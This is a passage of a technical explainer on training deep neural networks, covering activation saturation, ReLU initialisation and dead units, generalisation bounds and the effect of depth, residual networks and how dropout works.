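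Tanh flattens away from zero, so signals shrink slightly at each layer even when $n\,\mathrm{Var}[W]=1$. If the pre-activation variance is $K$, expanding tanh around zero gives a variance of about $K-2K^2$ in the next layer, so $K\approx1/(2l)$ after $l$ layers when $l$ is large. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) derives the same $1/l$ decay. After 50 layers the variance is about 0.01, whereas a factor of 1/3 per layer would leave $10^{-24}$. For much deeper networks, *Beyond Gaussian Initializations* (2025) proposes a scheme that kept tanh activations spread out through 10,000 layers at the start of training.

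### Glorot and Bengio's training experiments

In 2010 Glorot and Bengio trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units on computer-generated images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image showed one or two shapes (triangles, parallelograms or ellipses), and the network had to identify which of nine combinations it contained. They could generate as many new images as they needed, which largely rules out overfitting as a cause of poor results. They used mini-batches of ten and chose the learning rate separately for each kind of network.

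In a network with four hidden sigmoid layers, the activations of the top hidden layer fell almost to 0 very early in training, while the average activation in the other hidden layers stayed above 0.5. Learning slowed. Around epoch 100, the top layer slowly came out of saturation as the first hidden layer began to saturate. With five hidden layers, the top layer never came out of saturation.

In tanh networks with the standard initialisation, by contrast, the first hidden layer saturated first, then the second, and so on upwards. Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. Softsign layers saturated less, and all at the same time.

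Small ImageNet is a set of 37-by-37-pixel greyscale images in ten classes. The test errors for networks with five hidden layers, in per cent, were as follows.

| Activation function and initialisation | Shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, standard | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh, standard | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.9 | 70.58 |
| Tanh, normalised | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
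| Softsign, standard | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |
| Softsign, normalised | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.8 | 68.13 |

Guessing at random among nine classes gives an error of 88.9 per cent, so the sigmoid network learned very little about the shapes. On MNIST, the same design had an error within 0.6 percentage points of the best network's. For tanh, starting with larger weights cut the error on the shapes from 27 to 16 per cent, which suggests that large weights are not always the problem.

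### Saturation without large weights

Glorot and Bengio attribute the sigmoid result to the random lower layers at the start of training, not to large weights. These layers produce signals that carry little information about the correct class, so the output layer quickly learns to rely on its biases instead. The top hidden layer then adds mostly noise, and gradient descent can lower the loss by pushing that layer's activations towards 0. The tanh curve is steepest at an output of 0, but the sigmoid is flat there, so sigmoid units get stuck and block the gradient that the lower layers need to become useful.

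One observation supports this hypothesis. Sigmoid networks did not saturate in this way if their layers were first trained on unlabelled images, which gives the lower layers useful signals from the start.

Small changes to many weights can saturate a unit, as a rough calculation shows. Under the standard initialisation, the 1,000 weights into a unit have a norm of about 0.58. Suppose the units below have an average activation of 0.5 and every weight falls by 0.01. The pre-activation then drops by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5. If it started at 0, the activation falls from 0.5 to 0.007, while the weight norm rises only to about 0.66.

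Weight growth can therefore cause saturation, but saturation can also occur without it. When the incoming activations are all positive, many small weight changes in the same direction are enough to saturate a unit. Limiting the weight norm would probably not have prevented the early saturation in these sigmoid networks.

The sigmoid has two problems besides its flat ends. Its slope at zero is 1/4, which shrinks the variance by a further factor of 16 in every layer, and its output at zero is 0.5 rather than 0. Xu, Huang and Li (2016), in *Revise Saturated Activation Functions*, corrected both with the function $4\sigma(z)-2$, which still saturates, at −2 and 2. They trained a 33-layer convolutional network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Training diverged with the ordinary sigmoid. With the rescaled sigmoid, the network reached a test accuracy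 of 59.1 per cent, compared with 62.0 for tanh and 67.9 for ReLU.

Xu and colleagues also tried a tanh with its negative half scaled down to a quarter. It reached 70.4 per cent, close to the 70.6 per cent of leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero and never saturates. They concluded that saturation does not explain slow training, but they suspected that most pre-activations stayed close to zero, in which case the units rarely reached the flat parts of their curves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a saturating function can work well, but weaker evidence that saturated units do no harm.

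Saturation late in training may do little harm, because a network that already classifies its examples correctly has little left to learn from them, and a weak gradient matters less than at the start. Pretorius (2020), in *Activation functions in deep neural networks*, trained networks with two to eight hidden layers, using Glorot and Bengio's initialisation for the sigmoid ones. In a trained four-layer sigmoid network, the activations were concentrated near 0 and 1, but the network had learned its MNIST training images almost perfectly. Deeper sigmoid networks with 200 units per layer struggled to fit CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation but managed with it.

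### What ReLU changes

A ReLU unit is active when its pre-activation is positive. Tripling an active unit's weights leaves its slope at 1 and triples the error that passes back through it. Large weights in a ReLU network are therefore more likely to make gradients explode than vanish. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes deep ReLU networks as much easier to train than deep sigmoid networks.

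ReLU needs a different initialisation, because it sets about half of the pre-activations to zero at the start. This halves the mean square of the signal:

$$\mathrm{Var}[z^{(l)}]=\tfrac12\,n_{l-1}\,\mathrm{Var}[W^{(l)}]\,\mathrm{Var}[z^{(l-1)}].$$

In a ReLU network, the signal stays the same size across layers if $n_{l-1}\mathrm{Var}[W^{(l)}]=2$. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derived an initialisation from this condition and used it to train very deep networks from scratch. With Glorot and Bengio's value of 1, the variance would fall to about a billionth of its original value over 30 layers. *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* analyses a 30-layer network that trained with the ReLU rule but not with Glorot and Bengio's.

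Such rules hold on average over many random draws of the weights, but a single narrow network can deviate a lot. In a network with one unit per layer, a linear activation function and normally distributed weights of variance 1, the average squared signal stays constant, yet a typical layer shrinks the signal to about 0.53 of its size. Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved in *How to Start Training* that fully connected ReLU networks avoid this problem if the sum of the reciprocals of their layer widths stays small. This sum is 0.005 for five layers of 1,000 units and 5 for fifty layers of ten units.

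### Dead units

ReLU is flat below zero but does not saturate above it. A ReLU unit is dead if its pre-activation is negative on every input. It then always outputs zero and passes no error back to the layer below. Its weights receive no gradient, whereas those of a saturated sigmoid unit still receive a small one.

A dead unit can revive if the layers below it change, since they still learn through other units. A dead unit in the first hidden layer cannot revive this way because its inputs are fixed. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that units are often inactive for individual steps but rarely throughout training.

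A whole layer can also output all zeros from the start, though this is a danger only in narrow networks. With zero biases and symmetrically distributed weights, each unit has an even chance of being off for a given input, so all $n$ units of a layer are off with probability $2^{-n}$. In a network with ten layers of two units each, a given input has only about a 6 per cent chance of producing a nonzero output in every layer. With 100 units per layer, a whole layer is almost never off. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) derives upper and lower bounds on this risk and gives an initialisation that prevents it.

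A layer can output a large share of zeros without having many dead units, because different units may respond to different inputs. In the trained networks of *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), between 51 and 79 per cent of the units in one late layer were inactive for some classes and active for others, so they still helped to tell the classes apart.

### Why pre-activations drift downwards

ReLU units tend to become less active during training. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, units in layers without shortcut connections were generally active less than half of the time, and those nearer the output were less active. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) found that 71 per cent of pre-activations were negative in a fully connected ReLU network and 89 per cent in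 a small language model.

They also prove why the drift begins. Let $v_i$ be the effect of unit $i$ on the network's outputs through the random layers above it, and let $y$ be the target. With the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert\sum_j a_jv_j-y\rVert^2$, the gradient for an active unit is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}=v_i\cdot\Big(\sum_j a_jv_j-y\Big).$$

The effects $v_i$ are random with mean zero, so the term with $y$ averages to zero. The term $a_i\,v_i\cdot v_i$ is positive, and Shvetsov and colleagues show that the remaining terms are not negative on average. Gradient descent therefore lowers the pre-activation. For cross-entropy, they prove that the same result holds approximately.

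The reasoning resembles Glorot and Bengio's from 2010. A unit's random contribution to the output increases the loss, so training reduces that contribution. Because ReLU activations are never negative, the weights between hidden layers tend to decrease together, which lowers the pre-activations for many inputs at once. Shvetsov and colleagues saw this drift even when they trained on random numbers. The drift did little damage by itself, since performance across several architectures barely changed until about 70 per cent of the activations were zero.

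This proof covers only the start of training. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, explain how the drift can start again each time a network moves on to a new task. While learning a task, the network aligns its output weights with the current labels. When the labels change, its confident old answers are wrong, and the gradient pushes down the units that supported them. In a simplified model with one hidden layer and random labels, the average downward push on a unit is proportional to

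$$\sum_n K_n\,\sigma(z_n)\,\sigma'(z_n),\qquad K_n=\mu\cdot x_n+1,$$

where $z_n$ is the unit's pre-activation on input $x_n$, and $\mu$ is the mean input. The first part of $K_n$ comes from the weights and the 1 from the bias. In deeper layers, changes in the layers below also move the mean pre-activation.

For ReLU, $\sigma(z)\sigma'(z)$ is $z$ when the unit is active and zero otherwise, so with non-negative inputs nothing in the model pushes a unit back up. The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals $z$ above zero and $e^z-1$ below, so $\sigma(z)\sigma'(z)$ is negative for negative pre-activations and can reverse the push. The more spread out the pre-activations are, the further their mean must fall before this happens. If they are normally distributed, the push changes sign at a mean of −0.7 when the standard deviation is 1 and at −11 when it is 4.

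Larger weights usually widen this spread. Nakatsuka and Kubo tested the role of weight growth on networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. In each task, the networks had to memorise new random labels for the same 1,200 CIFAR-10 images. After the first task, they capped the norm of the weights entering each unit (a max-norm constraint). They measured accuracy on each mini-batch before the network trained on it and averaged the results over tasks 31 to 50.

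| Activation function | Without cap | With cap |
|---|---|---|
| ELU | 10.1% | 86.0% |
| ReLU | 11.3% | 11.3% |

Chance accuracy is 10 per cent. Using a cap to stop weight growth prevented the collapse in the ELU networks, which is direct evidence that growth contributed to it. The cap made no difference in the ReLU networks, and it lowered the accuracy of ELU networks by 2 percentage points on a sequence of tasks with real labels.

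For ReLU, blocking the paths that carry the downward push helped. When Nakatsuka and Kubo subtracted the mean from the images and from the outputs of both hidden layers, accuracy over tasks 31 to 50 rose to 98.7 per cent. But over 200 tasks the biases drifted down instead, and accuracy fell to 63 per cent by the last 20 tasks. Suppressing the biases as well kept accuracy at 99 per cent.

A convolutional network with two convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers showed the same pattern. Over tasks 21 to 30, it averaged 49.5 per cent with centring alone and 94.2 per cent with both centring and limits on the biases. But with real labels, applying both measures to a fully connected network made it 6 to 12 percentage points worse on most of the tasks than applying neither.

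To isolate the effect of the slopes, Nakatsuka and Kubo changed only those that backpropagation used in the second hidden layer, which left the activations, predictions and weights the same at the moment of the change. Giving a worn-out network the slopes from early in its training raised its accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 percentage points, depending on the setting. Giving an early network the worn-out slopes lowered its accuracy by 6 to 68 points. In these networks, the loss of slope was itself a cause of slow learning on new tasks.

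## When deeper networks overfit more

Extra layers can make gradients vanish, which prevents a network from learning even its training examples. Deep networks that do learn them may overfit, because each added layer brings more weights and lets the network compute more functions, including ones that match accidents of the training set. On this reasoning, the generalisation gap should widen with depth. Several theoretical bounds grow steeply with the number of layers, but in experiments adding layers has sometimes widened the gap, sometimes narrowed it and sometimes left it unchanged.

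### The number of weights and their size

A network's VC dimension, a classical measure of how much it can fit, is the largest number of examples that it can label in every possible way with two labels. For a ReLU network with $P$ weights in $L$ layers, it grows roughly like $PL\log P$, so it increases with depth even if the number of weights stays fixed. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated $PL\log P$ for a residual network (one with shortcut connections) with 110 layers and 1.7 million weights, and got 2.7 billion, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. When the VC dimension is so far above the number of training examples, the theory gives no guarantee about error on new examples, and networks of ordinary size can in fact fit random labels.

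In 1998 Peter Bartlett proved that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. He considered networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, in which the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most $A$. With $n$ training examples, the error on new examples exceeds a measure of the training error by at most about $A^3/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of hidden units. Bartlett took this as support for weight decay and early stopping, which keep the weights small.

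### Products of layer norms

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended this approach to ReLU networks of any depth. They used the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the training inputs. A class with a high value can fit noise. If $\lVert W_l\rVert$ is the Euclidean norm of all the weights in layer $l$, they proved that

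$$\mathcal R_n(\text{network})\ \le\ 2^{L-1}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W_l\rVert\Big)\,\mathcal R_n(\text{linear}),$$

where the last term belongs to linear classifiers with a weight norm of at most 1 and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The width of the layers does not appear. The proof adds one layer at a time, and each layer costs a factor of 2 and its own norm.

If each layer has a norm of 1.2, the product of the norms is about 6 for 10 layers and 9,100 for 50. The linear term shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so making up for the larger product would take about two million times as many training examples, even ignoring the factor $2^{L-1}$.

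Neyshabur and colleagues also showed that some exponential growth is unavoidable if we only limit the norms. There are 1,024 possible inputs made up of ten entries of 1 or −1. A network can memorise any labelling of them with one hidden unit per input, which responds only to that input, and an output unit that gives each hidden unit a weight of 1 or −1. By their count, the product of the two layer norms is about 3,200. Further layers can pass the result on with a weight of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. In a ReLU network, we can scale one layer up and another down by the same factor without changing the output, so we can give every layer the same norm. That norm is 57 with two layers, 2.2 with ten and only about 1.2 with fifty.

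A limit on each layer's norm therefore restricts a deep network much less than a shallow one. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) says the exponential dependence on depth is tight unless the weights meet further conditions, although the constant factor per layer may be too large. But the construction proves only that some weights memorise the labels. It gives no reason to think that gradient descent finds them when the labels follow a simpler rule.

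Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replaced the Euclidean norm with the spectral norm $s_l$, the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector. The difference is large. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights under the standard initialisation that Glorot and Bengio studied, the Euclidean norm is about 18 and the spectral norm about 1.15. For ReLU networks, their bound is, up to logarithmic factors and a term for bad luck in the sample,

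$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \text{share of training margins below }\gamma\ +\ \frac{\lVert X\rVert}{\gamma\,n}\,\prod_{l}s_l\,\Big(\sum_l (b_l/s_l)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, $\lVert X\rVert$ is the norm of all the training inputs taken together, and $b_l$ is the sum of the norms of each unit's incoming weights in layer $l$. Since $\lVert X\rVert$ grows like $\sqrt n$, the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If all layers are alike, the sum contributes a factor of $L^{1.5}$, but the product dominates once the spectral norms exceed 1.

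Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps ordinary weight growth from inflating the bound. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies both the product and every margin by ten, so the ratio stays the same. A bound that included the margin but not the norms would be false, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, because rescaling the weights could make the margins as large as we like.

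In 2017 Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, using either true or random labels. The product of the layers' spectral norms closely tracked the generalisation gap, but the overall weight norm did not. The product kept rising after the gap had levelled off, and dividing by the margins removed this growth. Adding weight decay made no visible difference to the normalised margins. These comparisons vary the labels, data sets and epochs, but not the depth of the network.

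### What a loose bound can show

Test error cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. Li and Xu evaluated the 2017 bound for fully connected networks with nine hidden layers trained on MNIST and got values between $2\times10^{15}$ and $1.5\times10^{16}$. The measured gap was between 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points. When the width increased from 256 to 2,048 units, the bound rose almost fivefold, while the gap fell from 1.9 to 1.6 points.

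The product of spectral norms is a loose bound partly because a signal grows by that much only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. This rarely happens in real networks. Under the standard initialisation, each layer of a nearly linear network typically shrinks a signal to 0.58 of its size, although the layer's spectral norm is 1.15. After ten layers, the product of norms allows for fourfold growth, but the typical signal has shrunk to 0.4 per cent of its original size, so the product is about a thousand times too high.

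An upper bound of this kind proves that small norms, large margins and enough data are sufficient for a small gap. Researchers can also use it to decide what to measure, as in the AlexNet experiment. But the gap can shrink with depth even when the bound grows, so the bound cannot establish that deeper networks overfit more.

### Counting the functions a network can compute

Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow*, reach much milder conclusions about depth by assuming that all activations stay within a bounded region. Sigmoid units, tanh units, clipping and normalisation layers all ensure this. They then count roughly how many functions the network can compute that differ by more than a resolution $\varepsilon$. This count is the covering number $N$, the smallest number of functions needed so that every function the network can compute lies within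 $\varepsilon$ of one of them.

Suppose that each layer has $p$ parameters and stretches distances by a factor of at most $\Lambda$, with $\Lambda$ above 1. A small error in one layer can then grow through the later layers, so we have to specify each layer more precisely in a deeper network. The logarithm of the covering number is at most about

$$\log N\ \lesssim\ L\,p\,\big(L\log\Lambda+\log(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

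The product $\Lambda^L$ enters only through its logarithm, because the number of digits needed to specify a parameter grows with the logarithm of the precision. With $\Lambda=1.2$ and 50 layers, we need to specify each parameter about 9,100 times more finely, which takes four more decimal places.

From this, Sonoda and colleagues bound the estimation error, the part of the test error that comes from the finite sample. The bound grows in proportion to $L$ if the layers stretch distances and like $\sqrt{L\log L}$ if they do not. Going from 10 to 50 layers raises the bound about fivefold at most, whereas the product of norms rises 1,470-fold. They checked all their proofs by computer in the Lean proof language.

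For some layers, the number of distinguishable functions a network can compute stops growing with depth. In one example, each layer of the network is one of two ReLU layers on the numbers between 0 and 1, which compute $x/4$ and $(x+3)/4$. Four later layers shrink any difference made by earlier ones to 1/256 of its size, so at a resolution of 0.01 the number of distinguishable functions stops rising after four layers. With two layers that expand part of the range twentyfold, the number doubles with every added layer, so its logarithm grows only in proportion to depth.

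If the activations can grow without limit, the product of norms reappears, because the outputs may spread over a range as large as that product. The analysis also holds the width and the type of layer fixed, so it compares deep networks with shallower ones of the same kind and does not cover replacing depth with width.

Huang, Sun and Wu (2026), in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, limit the effect of depth in another way. In their residual networks, each layer adds a correction to its input, and the size of the correction shrinks as the number of layers grows:

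$$a^{(l+1)}=a^{(l)}+\frac{T}{L}\,F_l\big(a^{(l)}\big),$$

where $F_l$ is a small network with its own weights and $T$ is a constant. If a single correction can stretch the signal by a factor of at most $1+c/L$, then all $L$ of them together stretch it by less than $e^c$. The leading term of their bound on the gap accordingly does not depend on the number of layers. It does grow exponentially with $T$, so a designer who raises $T$ along with the depth loses the benefit. The table compares the three ways in which depth can enter a bound, with $c=2$ in the last column.

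| Layers | Product with a norm of 1.2 per layer | Logarithm of that product | Product with a factor of $1+2/L$ per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 83 million | 18.2 | 7.2 |

### Residual networks with 20 to 1,202 layers

Many reports of deep networks doing worse on test data reflect poor training rather than overfitting. For example, He and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks without shortcuts in 2015, and at 110 layers their error was above 60 per cent. Networks with shortcuts trained well, so they are a better test of whether deeper networks overfit more. Li and Xu trained networks of the same design in 2026.

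| Layers | Weights | Test error, He and colleagues (2015) | Generalisation gap, Li and Xu (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% | 7.52 points |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 7.51% | 6.95 points |
| 44 | 0.66 million | 7.17% | 6.27 points |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% | 6.37 points |
| 74 | 1.14 million | – | 6.15 points |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% | 5.76 points |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% | – |

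In Li and Xu's experiments, depth helped up to 110 layers. The training error was already 0.16 per cent with 20 layers and practically zero from 56 layers on, so the gap between training and test error narrowed because the networks did better on new images. Li and Xu attribute this to the activations, which use fewer independent directions in the deeper networks. A complexity measure based on this idea fell along with the gap, from 8.8 million at 20 layers to 2.6 million at 110. Even the lower figure is far more than the number of training images, which makes it too large to give a meaningful bound on the error.

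The network with 1,202 layers had a higher test error than the one with 110, although its training error was below 0.1 per cent. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since 19.4 million weights may be too many for such a small data set. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because five runs with 110 layers had an average test error of 6.61 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.16 points.

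Optimisation may explain some of the difference, however. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) reports that the original design ended with a visibly higher training loss at 1,001 layers than at 164, and did not begin to converge with 2,000 layers or more. Two networks can classify nearly all their training images correctly and still differ in training loss. I still think overfitting explains most of the difference, but a single comparison in which the number of weights also rose elevenfold is weak evidence about the effect of depth itself.

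He and colleagues found in 2015, however, that error kept falling with depth on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. It fell from 24.5 per cent with 34 layers to 22.9 with 50, 21.8 with 101 and 21.4 with 152.

### Test loss that falls and then rises

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, found a turning point at more ordinary depths. They trained residual networks with 10 to 100 layers for 500 epochs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, half the usual training set. They used batch normalisation in all the networks and randomly cropped and flipped the training images. They tested three widths, with 16, 32 or 64 channels (the convolutional counterpart of units) in the first stage, and averaged each result over three runs.

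At all three widths, the test loss first fell with depth and then rose. Optimisation failure cannot explain the rise, because all these networks reached a loss near zero on their training images. Growing scores are also unlikely to be the cause, because Nichani and colleagues used squared error instead of cross-entropy.

The rise in test loss also appeared with only 5,000 training images. It did not clearly appear in narrower networks with 8 channels, where test loss levelled off and training loss had not yet reached zero.

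The position of the extra layers also mattered. To go beyond 30 layers, Nichani and colleagues added layers only to the third of the network's four stages. In a separate comparison, adding layers there did more harm than adding them to the first stage, so the depth at which the curve turns is specific to this way of deepening a network.

Nichani and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the deep networks' greater capacity, but their own theory suggests that depth can cause it without adding capacity. They analysed infinitely wide convolutional networks without activation functions. Such a network computes a linear function of the image at any depth, so extra layers add no capacity. Many linear functions fit the training data, and depth only changes which one gradient descent finds. In their analysis, shallow networks average over large areas of the image, very deep ones treat pixels almost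 separately, and those in between combine neighbouring pixels at a useful scale. The test loss again falls and then rises as depth increases.

Experiments on convolutional networks without shortcuts fit this account. As Nichani and colleagues added layers, test accuracy eventually fell towards that of a fully connected network, and sometimes below it, even after training accuracy had reached 100 per cent. A fully connected network has no built-in bias towards combining neighbouring pixels. Extra depth can thus hurt by weakening a helpful bias of the architecture, without increasing the number of functions the network can compute.

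### Depth compared with width

Widening a network also adds weights, but it did not have the same effect. In the 2021 experiments, wider residual networks of a fixed depth had a lower test error, even though all of them fitted their training images. More recently, Li and Xu widened fully connected networks with nine hidden layers from 64 to 4,096 units, which raised the number of weights from 6 million to 115 million. The gap on MNIST stayed between 1.6 and 2.2 points, with no clear trend.

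The number of weights alone therefore does not explain why very deep networks sometimes do worse. Widening a layer adds terms to the sums that the next layer computes, whereas adding a layer applies another function to the output of earlier layers. The norm-based bounds reflect this difference only qualitatively. Each layer multiplies the bound by another factor, while the number of units hardly matters once the norms are fixed, but the bounds vastly overestimate how much depth worsens generalisation.

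### Two layers instead of four

A network can also carry out a deeper computation without extra weights by applying the same layers repeatedly. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) does this with the Tiny Recursive Model, in which one small network repeatedly updates a working state and a proposed answer. Its steps, written out in sequence, form a feed-forward network whose layers share their weights.

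One of the tasks was to solve very hard Sudokus after training on only 1,000 of them, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that respect the rules. A version with four layers and 10 million weights solved 79.5 per cent of the 423,000 test puzzles, while one with two layers and 5 million weights solved 87.4 per cent.

But the number of recursions rose as the number of layers fell, so halving the number of distinct layers hardly changed the length of the computation. The four-layer network updated its working state three times before each new answer, and the two-layer network did so six times. Each ran through three such cycles, so the effective depth was 3 × (3 + 1) × 4 = 48 layers for the four-layer network and 3 × (6 + 1) × 2 = 42 for the two-layer network.

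A longer computation at first made the two-layer network much more accurate. Accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent at an effective depth of 7 to 81.9 at 20 and 87.4 at 42, then fell to 84.2 at 72. The experiment is therefore evidence against adding new layers when data are scarce, but it gives no reason to prefer short computations.

Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfitted, but says that no theory backs this explanation. The covering number provides partial theoretical support. If all the layers share their weights, we have to specify the weights of only one layer, and the factor $L$ in front of $p$ in the formula disappears. Reusing a layer then increases the covering number much less than adding a new one. But the published comparison lists test accuracy without training accuracy, so the four-layer version may also have been harder to train.

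### Data, interpolation and architecture

The effect of adding layers depends heavily on whether the network already fits its training data. Before it does, an extra layer can lower the training and test error together, as it did on ImageNet. Once the network fits the data exactly, the training error cannot fall further, and depth matters only because it influences which of the fitting functions the network learns. That influence can still help, as Li and Xu's gap kept narrowing between 56 and 110 layers, when the training error was already practically zero.

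More data should allow for more depth. Sonoda and colleagues derive this by balancing the estimation error, which tends to grow with depth, against the approximation error, which remains because a shallow network cannot represent the target well. If, with $L$ layers and $n$ training examples, the approximation error falls like $1/L^2$ and the estimation error grows like $\sqrt{L/n}$, the best depth is proportional to $n^{1/5}$, so doubling it would take 32 times as much data. In experiments, extra layers hurt with 1,000 Sudokus, while depth still helped at 152 layers on ImageNet, which is roughly the order the theory predicts.

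The experiments of Huang and colleagues show that a small data set does not always favour a shallow network. They trained scaled residual networks of the kind described above on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Each network had four blocks, with 3 to 32 layers per block. The gap between test loss and training loss did not grow with the number of layers on any data set. With $T=6$, the curves for 12 and 24 layers per block largely overlapped.

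They also varied the number of training images. The table gives test accuracy for $T=6$.

| Data set | Training images | 6 layers per block | 24 layers per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 49.2% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| SVHN | 10,000 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| SVHN | 50,000 | 95.8% | 95.7% |

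On CIFAR-100, the deeper network gained more with 10,000 images than with 50,000, although a simple trade-off between depth and data would suggest the opposite. Much of this is probably due to the scaling factor, which cuts each correction to a quarter when the number of layers quadruples. The deeper network therefore carries out a similar transformation in smaller steps.

Ordinary residual networks have no such factor, but training can produce a weaker version of the same effect. In 2015 He and colleagues measured each layer's output before it was added to the shortcut, and found that these outputs were smaller in networks with 56 and 110 layers than in one with 20, so each layer of a deeper network changed the signal less. This may be why moderate increases in depth did no harm in their networks, but nothing in the design guarantees that the effect continues to 1,202 layers.

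## How dropout works

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting in large networks trained on few examples. The network keeps its full size, but each training example passes through only a random selection of its units. As a result, the full network acts roughly like an average of many smaller ones, and training produces different weights than it would without dropout.

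### Training and testing

For each training example, dropout draws a random mask with one entry $r_j$ per unit. The entry is 1 with probability $p$, the retention probability, and 0 otherwise, so the dropout rate is $1-p$. The next layer then computes

$$z_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,r_j\,a_j+b_k.$$

Backpropagation runs through the units that remain. A dropped unit passes nothing forward, and the weights into and out of it get zero gradient from that example. Each example in a mini-batch has its own mask, and gradient descent averages the gradients as usual. Dropout never removes output units. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) often got the best results with $p=0.5$ for hidden units and $p=0.8$ for inputs.

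At test time all units are present, so with $p=0.5$ the next layer would receive twice as much input on average as in training. The original method corrects this by multiplying the outgoing weights by $p$ at test time. Inverted dropout, now the common form, divides the remaining activations by $p$ during training and leaves the test network unchanged. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) describes inverted dropout as the form used in practice.

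Suppose three units contribute 1, −1 and 3 to a pre-activation, the bias is zero and $p=0.5$.

| Pre-activation | Original form | Inverted form |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with the second unit dropped | 4 | 8 |
| Training, average over all masks | 1.5 | 3 |
| Test | 1.5 | 3 |

Srivastava and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent if we scale the learning rate and initial weights to match. The formulas below use the inverted form unless noted otherwise.

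### Averaging over subnetworks

A network with $N$ units that can each be on or off contains $2^N$ subnetworks, all sharing the same weights. For 1,000 units that is about $10^{301}$, so training uses only a tiny fraction of them and hardly ever uses the same one twice.

Averaging the predictions of many different models usually lowers the error, but training and running them separately is expensive. With dropout, one pass through the full network approximates such an average. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, Hinton and colleagues point out that the result is exactly a normalised geometric mean. To see why, take the original form with $p=0.5$ and keep all the inputs. Under mask $r$, the probability of class $k$ is

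$$q_k(r)=\frac{e^{s_k(r)}}{Z(r)},\qquad s_k(r)=\sum_j r_j\,w_{kj}\,a_j+b_k,$$

where $Z(r)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging the logarithm over all masks gives

$$\overline{\log q_k}=\sum_j \tfrac12\,w_{kj}\,a_j+b_k-\overline{\log Z}.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we exponentiate and normalise. This leaves the softmax of the full network with its output weights halved.

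For example, suppose two hidden units add 4 and −2 to the score of class A relative to class B. The four subnetworks have score differences of 2, 4, −2 and 0, and give class A probabilities of 0.88, 0.98, 0.12 and 0.50. The ordinary average of these probabilities is 0.62, whereas the full network with halved weights has a score difference of 1 and gives class A a probability of 0.73. If A is the correct class, the full network has a loss of 0.31, and the subnetworks have an average loss of 0.74. Hinton and colleagues state that the full network always has a lower loss than the subnetworks' average unless all the subnetworks agree.

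With more hidden layers, or with dropout on the inputs, the full network only approximates the average over dropout masks. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2016) gives a small example with inputs 1 and −1, two hidden ReLU units and all weights equal to 1. The full network outputs 0 because the inputs cancel. With $p=0.5$ for inputs and hidden units, the output is 8 under one of the 16 masks, 4 under two and 0 under the rest, so the average output is 1.

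The approximation was much better in trained networks. On MNIST in 2014, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 sampled subnetworks to match the accuracy of the single scaled network, and further samples helped only slightly. *Maxout Networks* (2013) reports that in multilayer networks, too, the geometric mean of the sampled predictions moved closer to the scaled network's prediction with more samples.

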